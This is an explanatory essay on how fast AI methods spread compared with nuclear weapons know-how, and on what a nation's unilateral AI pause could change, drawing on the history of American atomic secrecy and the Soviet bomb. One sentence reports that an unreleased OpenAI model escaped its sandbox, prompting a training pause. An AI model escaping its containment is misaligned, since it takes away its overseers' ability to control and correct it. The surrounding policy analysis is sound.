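# How fast AI methods spread compared with nuclear weapons know-how, and what one nation's restraint can change

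## The question and the basic terms

When one country develops a powerful technology, others usually acquire it later. Diffusion is the spread of a capability, by any route, from those who had it first to others. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, and few countries have them. Artificial intelligence (AI) spreads much faster, and the leading developer's competitors are months behind it. Suppose a nation stops or slows its own AI development because it decides that AI is advancing too fast to be safe. If its competitors reach its level within months anyway, can its restraint change what the world's most capable AI can do, and when?

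The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date, including in models it has not yet shown to anyone. The leader is the country or developer at the frontier, and a follower is one trying to catch up. In arguments made in 2026, the leader is nearly always the United States and the follower China.

If the leader stops, the frontier stays where it is until a follower catches up, and then advances at that follower's pace. The standstill lasts for the follower's catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped today. This can differ a lot from the follower's lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Part of a follower's progress comes from copying, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. In an illustrative scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist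 Gan (2026), a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower with more computing power could need much less time.

American politicians tend to discuss AI restraint in terms of who is ahead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's worry that Americans who paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Both worries are about losing the lead, which is separate from whether the frontier moves. A nation that stopped could lose its lead and still delay by a year or so the date when anyone builds the next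 level of AI.

People who want AI to slow down also disagree about whether the United States should pause before China does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has been calling for slower progress since September 2026. But in a post on 6 December, he opposed an American pause unless China joins it, and rated the chances of that "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, that the United States should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if the talks fail and China seems set on racing. Much of this disagreement is about what followers would do without a leader,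 and that depends on what it takes to build the technology.

### What a nuclear weapon requires

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei by neutrons. Each split releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. This chain reaction sustains itself only if there is enough material in one place, and the minimum amount needed is called the critical mass.

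The hardest part of a nuclear weapon to get is the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every such weapon needs. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, so a state has to separate that isotope in an enrichment plant or produce plutonium in a reactor. The Davidson Institute, part of Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science, gives this as the first reason a fission bomb is so complicated to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes that a bomb roughly the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki takes only 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) points out that a sophisticated design can use considerably less.

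The builder also needs a design that brings the material to critical mass fast enough to explode. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* gives a basic account that anyone can now read: in the Hiroshima bomb, a gun shot a hollow cylinder of uranium-235 at a plug of the same metal, and neither piece was a critical mass alone.

Turning the principle into a weapon takes physicists, engineers, materials scientists, chemists and computer scientists, as well as the industrial plant they need, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uranium Isn’t Enough for a Nuclear Bomb* (2024). Some of what these people know is tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to write down and is learned by doing or from those who can already do it.

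A state can read everything ever published about nuclear bombs and still have no plutonium. The material cannot be copied, so each new bomb needs its own kilograms of it, and a state that gives a bomb away has one fewer.

### What a frontier model requires

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a working program. Building a frontier model takes compute, data, methods and people. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and do experiments, and it requires chips, data centres and electricity. Data is the text, code, images and other material from which the model learns. The methods are the model's design and the recipe for training it. Some of this is in published papers, and only the developer's staff know the rest. Some of the skill is tacit, as it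 is in building nuclear weapons.

During training, a program repeatedly feeds data through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails here because a trained AI model is a file. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the owner's copy intact. A thief who takes a model's weights has the finished product, while one who takes a bomb's blueprint still needs plutonium. But the weights alone don't enable the thief to build a better model. That takes compute, data, methods and people, and a follower who has only copied models may lack several of these.

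### Open-weight models, closed models and access through a service

An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. Users can run it on their own hardware and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new material to change what it does. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such releases come with "no undo button" because people can keep copying and sharing the weights indefinitely, whatever the developer later decides. They also point out that many developers who describe a release as open withhold the training data or the full code, so someone who downloads the weights could not rebuild the model from scratch.

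The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Other people can use the model, if at all, only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. The developer's computers run the model, and users receive only the output. The developer can refuse a customer, keep records of use, or switch the model off.

The developer cannot easily control outputs after sending them to users. A rival can collect many thousands of answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Selling access therefore still gives something away, though less than releasing the weights does.

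### Secrecy, export control and restraint

People arguing about AI or nuclear weapons often conflate secrecy, export control and restraint. Secrecy means hiding knowledge, for instance by classifying a bomb design or not publishing a training method. Export control means withholding goods, such as centrifuge parts or advanced chips, from foreign buyers. Restraint means not building the weapon or AI system oneself. Secrecy and export control are meant to limit what others can do, and neither requires a nation to slow its own work. A country can race ahead in secret, publish all its research while refusing to sell chips, or stop building while its old papers remain online for anyone to use.

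Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that compute gives governments real leverage because frontier AI needs a great deal of it and it comes from a very specific supply chain. Research on methods is much harder to monitor or prevent. Arbel and Tokson describe models in private companies' networked data centres as easier targets for spies than nuclear secrets in classified government facilities.

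Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together. When a nation decides to stop or slow its own development without a matching promise from others, the usual term is unilateral restraint. It comes in two forms. A nation that is ahead can spend some of its lead on safety work and still be ahead at the end, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Or a nation can stop even though it will fall behind, which is "dropping out of the race". The first can turn into the second if the restraint lasts longer than rivals need to catch up.

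Stopping and slowing also differ. The programme that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out is a slowdown that leaves training and technical progress going, and in a sequel two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". (Some writers use the word restraint for something else again. For Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, it means showing rivals that one would not use powerful AI to threaten them, which a nation could try to do while building at full speed.)

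Confusing these policies leads to bad inferences. A nation that stops training models can still refuse to sell chips. People often overlook this when they argue that if America stops, China will simply carry on with American chips and American ideas. Amodei's plan, for example, combines slower development, talks with China, and continued export controls. Whether a follower would carry on as before depends on the whole combination of policies.

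### Four things a nation might stop

In the strict sense, restraint applies to building. But people who say that a country should "stop AI" may mean stopping any of four activities, and stopping each one affects followers differently.

The most drastic form of restraint is to stop developing, meaning to stop making more capable models. This has a narrow and a wide version. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, discusses a company that halts its frontier training runs, and notes that it could also halt the small-scale experiments that lead to better methods. In the narrow version, only the training runs stop and the methods keep improving, so whoever trains next, at home or abroad, may start from better methods.

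A nation could instead stop releasing new models, either as downloadable weights or through a service. The frontier would keep advancing, but out of public view. Followers would have no new models to download or distil, and they would no longer learn from releases which approaches work. Arbel and Tokson argue that a release can show competitors that an approach works, and so where to put their effort, even when the developer keeps the method secret.

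Publishing is separate from both. A company can release a model and say almost nothing about how it made it, and a university can publish a training method without building a large model. A ban on papers and code would slow the spread of methods but would not affect the weights already in circulation.

Finally, a nation could stop selling access, either to everyone or only to foreigners. That denies rivals outputs they might train on. It also takes away income from sales, which the other measures may largely preserve, at least for a while.

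If a leading nation forbids its companies to train new models but lets them keep selling access to old ones, its own capability stops advancing, but the companies still earn money and run their data centres. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed uses half of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. The ban frees the half used for capability research for safety research and serving customers. If the nation keeps adding chips during the ban, as Gan assumes, it can restart later with more compute than it had when it stopped.

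Followers can keep buying answers from the leading nation's old models and training on them. This helps them reach roughly the level where that nation stopped, though it helps less as they get closer. To go further, they have to do their own research. If the nation also cut off access, followers would probably take longer to catch up. If it instead kept training new models but sold nothing abroad, followers would have less to learn from, but the frontier would keep advancing.

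Individual companies have already tried something close to the first policy. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the enclosed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks from November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's account. Neither pause bound the company's American rivals, so neither shows what would happen if a whole nation stopped.

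## What has to spread before others have the capability

A capability does not spread all at once. A country may know that a weapon is possible years before it learns how to make one, and may then know how for decades without having the materials. Five ingredients can spread separately:

- the knowledge that something is possible
- written knowledge, which is anything that fits in a paper, a drawing or a computer program
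- tacit knowledge
- physical inputs, such as fissile material or chips
- the finished product, meaning a working bomb or the weights of a trained model

### Knowing that it is possible

During the Second World War, many scientists on both sides thought an atomic bomb was impossible, or would take too much of a country's resources to be worth attempting in wartime. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, was secret. But the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed that such a weapon was possible and that the United States had made one, which Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, calls "the biggest secret".

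Knowing that a bomb is feasible affects what governments will pay for. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, asked President Roosevelt to approve a full-scale effort only after three scientific committees had studied the problem and the last had reported that a bomb might be feasible within a reasonable time. Dennis describes this in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal. After Hiroshima, governments knew a bomb was feasible without such studies.

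Later bombs had a similar effect. Britain's first test, in 1952, undermined the French belief that only a superpower could build one, and China's, in 1964, showed developing countries that they did not have to be highly industrialised (MacKenzie 1996, in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi). The Soviet case is less clear, because Stalin probably knew about the American bomb from spies before Hiroshima. But according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the Soviet government was not convinced until 1945 that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. It then expanded a modest research effort into an all-out programme, partly because it felt threatened by the West.

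A demonstration can also save followers from trying approaches that fail. The Americans had worked on two fissile materials and two types of bomb because they did not know which would succeed. Once both had worked, the Soviet programme could safely concentrate on one.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, describes something similar among AI companies. It calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954. Once one company makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put effort into it. Within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, several other companies had their own models that work through a problem at length before answering. But in Epoch AI's illustration, even a company that understood a rival's new model immediately might need three months to train its own.

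The first atomic explosion proved once and for all that such bombs were possible, but in AI someone has to be the first to prove that each new level of capability is possible. If the leader stops or keeps its results to itself, followers have to decide without its example which expensive ideas to try.

### Written knowledge and the Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American analysts worried about the "Nth country", whichever state would get the bomb next. In spring 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible weapon without using secret information. This became known as the Nth Country Experiment, and the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published its surviving records.

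A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists had to aim for an explosion big enough to matter militarily. They could read anything in the open literature and get help with computing, but they could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's reaction would give them a hint. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because they found it more interesting. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took three and ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967.

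Civilian officials who heard the physicists present the result were "stunned", according to the Nuclear Museum, while scientists were not surprised. Dobson remembered decades later that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the official report, had told the physicists their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Two reviewers at the laboratory thought the physicists' confidence in the design's predicted performance was unwarranted. The reviewers' own calculations, using programs the physicists did not have, did not match the prediction. Censors have removed most of the details.

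The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that there is no evidence the design would have worked as expected, and that people should not cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. Records in the National Security Archive's 2025 collection give some support to a more favourable view of the design. Frank told audiences at the time that the experiment was a success, and a State Department notice called the design "workable", but neither gave a figure for the size of the explosion. Three able people probably got most of the way to a design using a library and a computer, but the public record does not show how close they came.

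The experiment also left out most of what a real Nth country would have to do. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories and a weapons factory. An appendix to the report put the cost of a reactor and processing plants to supply the plutonium at about $60 million, with another $10 million a year and several hundred staff to run them. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and listed possible security leaks they had noticed there.

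Secrecy did not reliably contain the written knowledge behind more advanced weapons either. In 1979, Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, pieced together the central idea of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and encyclopedia articles, though this did not give him the means to build one. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, writes that his account was accurate enough that the American government went to court to stop its publication.

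### Tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), the article behind the *Knowing Machines* chapter, makes the best-known argument that written knowledge is not enough to build nuclear weapons. Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride one from a textbook. If designing and building bombs is partly like this, the skill can die out when people stop practising it. If every country stopped for two generations, later designers would still have the drawings but would have to reinvent much of the craft. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons in this qualified sense.

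MacKenzie and Spinardi draw some of their evidence from the Manhattan Project. The physicists had expected producing the fissile material to be the hard part. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because the job would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

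MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers said that even the best computer models were only approximations, and that good work depended on judgement, which they had learned from senior colleagues and from nuclear tests. Dennis adds that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only about fifty such designers at the height of the Cold War.

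The rest of the evidence comes from programmes that had help from an earlier one or bought what they could:

- Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy, and still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project.
- Britain took five years, although some of its team had worked at Los Alamos.
- Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China, and needed several years to master it.
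- Iraq bought much of the necessary equipment abroad, but still had no bomb in 1991, after some fifteen years. MacKenzie and Spinardi put this down largely to a lack of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed its reactor.

These cases are hard to interpret because the countries were also trying to produce fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit they cannot tell how long the design work alone would have taken.

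Livermore comes closest to a clean test. When it opened in 1952, its staff could read the secret Los Alamos documents and use American stocks of fissile material, but its first two test bombs failed embarrassingly. However, Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying. Foreign programmes had far less help, yet their first tests all seem to have succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their argument.

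There are other reasons to be cautious about treating tacit skill as a barrier. Some of the designers interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress the judgement they had gained from tests. What looked like tacit skill may sometimes have been written knowledge from metallurgy or engineering. Countries can also learn some of the relevant skills in a civilian nuclear industry. Skill also gradually gets built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA, which once depended on each laboratory having a technician with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that laboratories can buy.

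Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", not a show stopper. Programmes without it fail more often in their early stages, cost more and take longer. This seems right: the record supports a delay, probably of years, but no permanent protection. (A permanent loss of skill would take deliberate effort. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole weapons complex.)

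The tacit knowledge needed to build a frontier AI model is probably mostly judgement about experiments. Researchers have to judge which ideas to test, whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one, and what to do when an expensive training run starts to go wrong.

There is little direct evidence about how much tacit knowledge matters. The closest evidence is how followers use their compute. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to do research even when they copy the leaders' methods. But this does not show how much of the knowledge they lack is tacit, because the leaders also keep written recipes secret, and some of the followers' experiments presumably test their own ideas.

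I would expect tacit knowledge to hold followers back for less time in AI than it did with the bomb.

Researchers can train a small model and see the result within hours, while bomb designers had to wait for rare and expensive tests. AI companies also use their best models to speed up their own research, and Epoch AI expects the gains to grow over the next few years. A model that can do AI research holds some of the researchers' skill in its weights, much as a PCR machine replaces an exceptionally skilled technician.

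A pause could also reduce the leader's own skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi had a gap of two generations in mind, so a nation would probably lose little skill in a year or two without training runs. It could lose more if its researchers went to work for a follower.

### Physical inputs and the finished product

According to Wilson, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos during the war, later argued for controlling nuclear materials more than documents. Muth, in *Open-Source Nukes*, goes much further and proposes publishing tested designs for relatively small bombs. Muth argues that scarce, well-guarded fissile material is the real safeguard, while secrecy pushes states into dangerous experiments of their own. The National Security Archive agrees that fissile material is the biggest barrier but thinks design information still deserves protection. Pakistan's experience suggests that a state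 with a proven design still faces years of work, but publishing a design that others had already made easier to build could shorten that work.

At the frontier of AI, the scarce physical inputs are chips and the electricity to run them. Unlike the plutonium in a bomb, the chips that train one model can train the next. They also have ordinary commercial uses, and a follower that cannot buy enough of them may rent them through the cloud.

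The decisive difference between AI methods and nuclear weapons know-how is how useful a copy is. A country that copies a weapon design still needs a factory and fissile material, and even being given the material may not help much. China reportedly gave Pakistan enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, as well as the blueprints, but Dennis judges that this did little to speed up Pakistan's own programme.

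Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run as many copies of the model as their hardware allows, without understanding how the developer trained it. A large model may need a server full of specialised chips.

A copied model also loses relative value as the frontier advances. Early in the Cold War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued more generally in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy* that secret research sitting in a library could not protect a country for long, because knowledge elsewhere kept advancing. If the leader in AI stops, its best model goes out of date more slowly. A follower that obtained that model's weights would catch up almost immediately, so a nation that planned to stop would have a strong reason to secure them first.

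Chemical weapons are a useful third case because much of their chemistry is old and many of their ingredients are common. Proof that such weapons were possible spread quickly. Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain used it at Loos that September. But as with nuclear weapons, every new batch must be made in a plant.

| Ingredient | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | AI |
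| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge that it is possible | Public since Hiroshima in 1945 | Public since the gas attacks of 1915 | Spreads again with each new release or demonstration |
| Written knowledge | Basic principles are public; states keep detailed designs secret | Much of the chemistry is public | Many methods are public; companies keep their newest recipes secret |
| Tacit knowledge | Can take years to rebuild, even with a proven design | Matters for production, storage and use | Matters for building a better model, much less for running a copy |
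| Physical inputs | Fissile material, which is scarce and which each bomb uses up | Chemicals and equipment, many with ordinary industrial uses | Chips and electricity: a great deal to train a frontier model, far less to run one copy |
| Finished product | Giving a bomb away leaves one fewer | Each batch works once, and replacing it takes a plant | Weights cost almost nothing to copy and work on any sufficient hardware |

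## How American nuclear secrecy worked, and the Soviet bomb of 1949

From the summer of 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It tried to keep the written knowledge behind them secret, with stricter rules than it had ever applied to information in peacetime. The Soviet Union was trying to build its own and had spies inside the American programme.

### Wartime secrecy

Physicists, not governments, started nuclear secrecy. In February 1939, soon after German chemists split the uranium nucleus, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back their results so that Nazi Germany could not use them. This first attempt failed, partly because Szilard could not reach an agreement with the leading French team. But by June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing papers on fission before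 publication and sending the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the American rules, describes what followed.

One paper that the scientists held back showed that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. This may be the clearest case of secrecy slowing a nuclear programme. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had almost stopped printing articles about the atomic nucleus, and concluded from this that the work had become secret.

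The Manhattan Project relied on compartmentalization, which meant that people learned only what they needed for their own jobs. Officials split up the blueprints of the production plants and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that outsiders could not guess their purpose. Civilian scientists had introduced the practice in 1940 to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project from 1942, enforced it much more strictly.

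Compartments also slowed the Americans down. Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that compartments had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists, who had no such barriers, worked it out and told the Americans in mid-1941. Szilard thought the United States might have had bombs before the invasion of Europe without the compartments. He had fought with Groves throughout the war, so he probably overestimated their effect, but the history of the rules also records at least one significant delay.

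The secrecy system was better at keeping the project from newspapers, allies and Congress than at catching spies, as Groves later admitted. The historian Jonathan Hunt recounts this in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a collection of reviews of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data*.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a detailed account of the project, which Groves had commissioned from the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who reviewed Wellerstein's book for Inference (2021), Groves wanted a proper account of how the project had spent such vast sums. Two reviewers in the roundtable, Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, give another motive, which was to provide the public with enough information that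 it would not demand that others look for more.

The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission and described the huge effort needed to produce plutonium. It left out implosion, the technique of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives that was used in the Nagasaki bomb. The report focused on physics because the engineering was more sensitive. Lebovic and Mistry think this had the odd effect of leading readers to believe that "the secret" of the bomb was some hidden piece of atomic science.

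Soviet scientists had a Russian translation by the end of 1946. They could not learn how to build a bomb from it, but it showed them which methods of producing fissile material had worked on an industrial scale and were therefore worth funding.

### How an open bill became a secrecy law

Congress still had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime. The War Department's lawyers had drafted the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the armed forces a great deal of influence. Many Manhattan Project scientists objected, especially after the bill's House sponsor allowed only one day of public hearings. They went to Washington, formed a lobby and won over much of the public. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

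Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill in December 1945 that favoured civilian control and free research. Its first version distinguished "basic scientific information", which anyone could publish, from "related technical information", which the government could restrict. Witnesses doubted that anyone could separate the two. One said that in his experience they "run into one another in indescribable confusion".

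Then, in February 1946, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press. He was not very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important, but the leak badly damaged the campaign against secrecy, according to Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*. In April the Senate committee added a severe secrecy clause to McMahon's bill, and the House later added FBI background checks and the death penalty. Wilson suggests that without Groves's leak, the legal category at the centre of the new system might never have existed.

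Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946. The scientists had put up little resistance to the changes. Wellerstein argues that their movement had lost momentum and that they mainly wanted a law that kept the military from running everything. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* credits them with getting the restrictions on sharing scientific knowledge relaxed, which is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act. The scientists won civilian control, but Wellerstein considers the Act much worse on secrecy than May-Johnson, which would have left nuclear secrets under the same kind of rules as other military secrets.

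### Section 10 and "born secret" information

Section 10 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, also called the McMahon Act, began with two competing principles. The first barred any exchange of information with other nations on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The second encouraged the free exchange of ideas and criticism, which it treated as essential to scientific progress.

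Congress then created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" and all data on producing fissile material or using it to generate power. The only exception was data that the new civilian agency in charge, the Atomic Energy Commission, judged safe to publish.

The penalties depended on intent:

- Anyone who passed on Restricted Data in order to injure the United States could face execution or life in prison, but only if the jury recommended it.
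- Someone who only meant to help a foreign country could get up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine.
- For someone who merely had reason to believe that the data would be used in either way, the maximum was ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Congress dropped the death penalty in 1969, but under the U.S. Code a person who acquires such data with the intent to do harm can still get life in prison.

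An idea that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, whereas an ordinary military secret becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified". The rule applies even to people who don't work for the government, so a physicist with no security clearance could work out something about bombs on their own and then commit a crime by explaining it to a friend.

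Wellerstein traces this to clumsy drafting. McMahon's committee wanted the Commission to be able to enforce secrecy but not to create secrets. So Congress made the whole field secret and gave the Commission only the power to release information. Nobody gave much thought to private inventors, because the Act made nearly all nuclear technology a government monopoly. Wellerstein thinks the result is probably unconstitutional.

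In practice the government has mostly relied on polite requests. In 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies that it had already printed. In the 1960s, four companies gave up private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium when the Commission asked them to. The power is still alive: in 2001 the Secretary of Energy ruled that privately developed information about enriching uranium with lasers was Restricted Data. Steven Aftergood, reviewing Wellerstein's book for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the policy "constitutionally questionable". (Some people have proposed similar rules for AI.)

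Congress loosened the system in 1954, when it replaced the Act. American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The old law had let the Commission release information only if this would not harm national security at all, but the new one allowed release if there was no "undue risk" and required the Commission to keep reviewing what it still held back. The Commission could also share some Restricted Data with other nations under formal agreements. It released enough for an international conference in 1955 to fill sixteen volumes, and another in 1958 to fill thirty-three. But the born-secret doctrine survived, and Congress explicitly added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data.

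### The Progressive case

*The Progressive*, the small political magazine that had commissioned Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, was the only private party to defy the doctrine in court. In February 1979 its editors sent the draft to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's weapons work, and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The department replied that a significant part of the draft was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine refused. On 9 March the government obtained a temporary order against publication, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren replaced it with a preliminary injunction, to last while the case went on.

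Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, made the best case for nuclear secrecy of any court. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the magazine article alone, since that takes a large industry and skilled scientists. Some of the information was already public, but the article combined it with ideas he could not find in print, and could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example of a blind alley, he cited an elementary mistake about chain reactions that French physicists made in the late 1930s and that nobody noticed for about a year. Twenty-six years after the first American hydrogen bomb, only five countries had one. Others might get it eventually, but Warren thought it was worth delaying them. He weighed the harm to free speech from wrongly stopping the article against the possibility of nuclear war from wrongly allowing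 it.

This argument was weak because others could do what Morland had done. In an affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, an expert pointed out that the basic idea of the hydrogen bomb took up only eleven lines of the article, and suggested that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents. In a June 1979 recording in the archive of MPR (1979), the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter who had no contact with the magazine had spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. The court order barred Knoll from saying whether that article was accurate.

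In September the *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer and amateur researcher, that contained much the same information as Morland's article. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether it may punish people for thoughts that are "born secret."

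A government lawyer admitted that "nobody could know" what was already public. Officials who work with secret documents all day have little reason to search public libraries. Wellerstein told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that these officials are poor judges of what is still secret (D'Agostino, 2021).

### How long the monopoly was supposed to last

Americans made very different forecasts of how long they would be the only nuclear power. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and his deputy James Conant told the Secretary of War that any nation with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, made the same estimate of how long other nations would need to overcome the American head start. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up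 to twenty years.

The intelligence agencies' estimates fell in between. In October 1946 analysts at the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust a few days later, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, the CIA had repeated its forecast that the Soviets would have a bomb in mid-1953.

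The scientists' forecast came closest. They had argued that the basic physics was common knowledge and that Soviet physicists were good enough to retrace the American path. Groves was wrong more about materials than about secrecy. He believed the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's good uranium ore, and that Soviet industry was too backward to manage without it. But the Soviet Union mined poorer ore in Central Asia and eastern Europe, on a scale he had not expected.

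### How much time the spies saved

The scientists' forecasts left out espionage, so they could have been right by luck. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 was nearly a copy of it. If spying saved the Soviet Union five years, secrecy failed only because the Americans let spies in, but better security would have made little difference if the spying saved only a few months.

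David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet programme, estimates that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without information from spies, which would mean that spying saved it two or three years. One piece of evidence is that Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951, though by then they had also learned a good deal from building their copy of the American one.

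Some later historians think espionage saved less time. In the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, Lebovic and Mistry report Wellerstein's view that espionage did not speed up the Soviet bomb "by much, if at all". Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the Soviet programme used Fuchs's material to check its own results, to coordinate its research and as a target, but never as a blueprint. The historian Michael Gordin says copying was slow partly because Soviet solder, washers and epoxies differed from American ones, so engineers had to measure the properties of their own materials even where they had the full American details.

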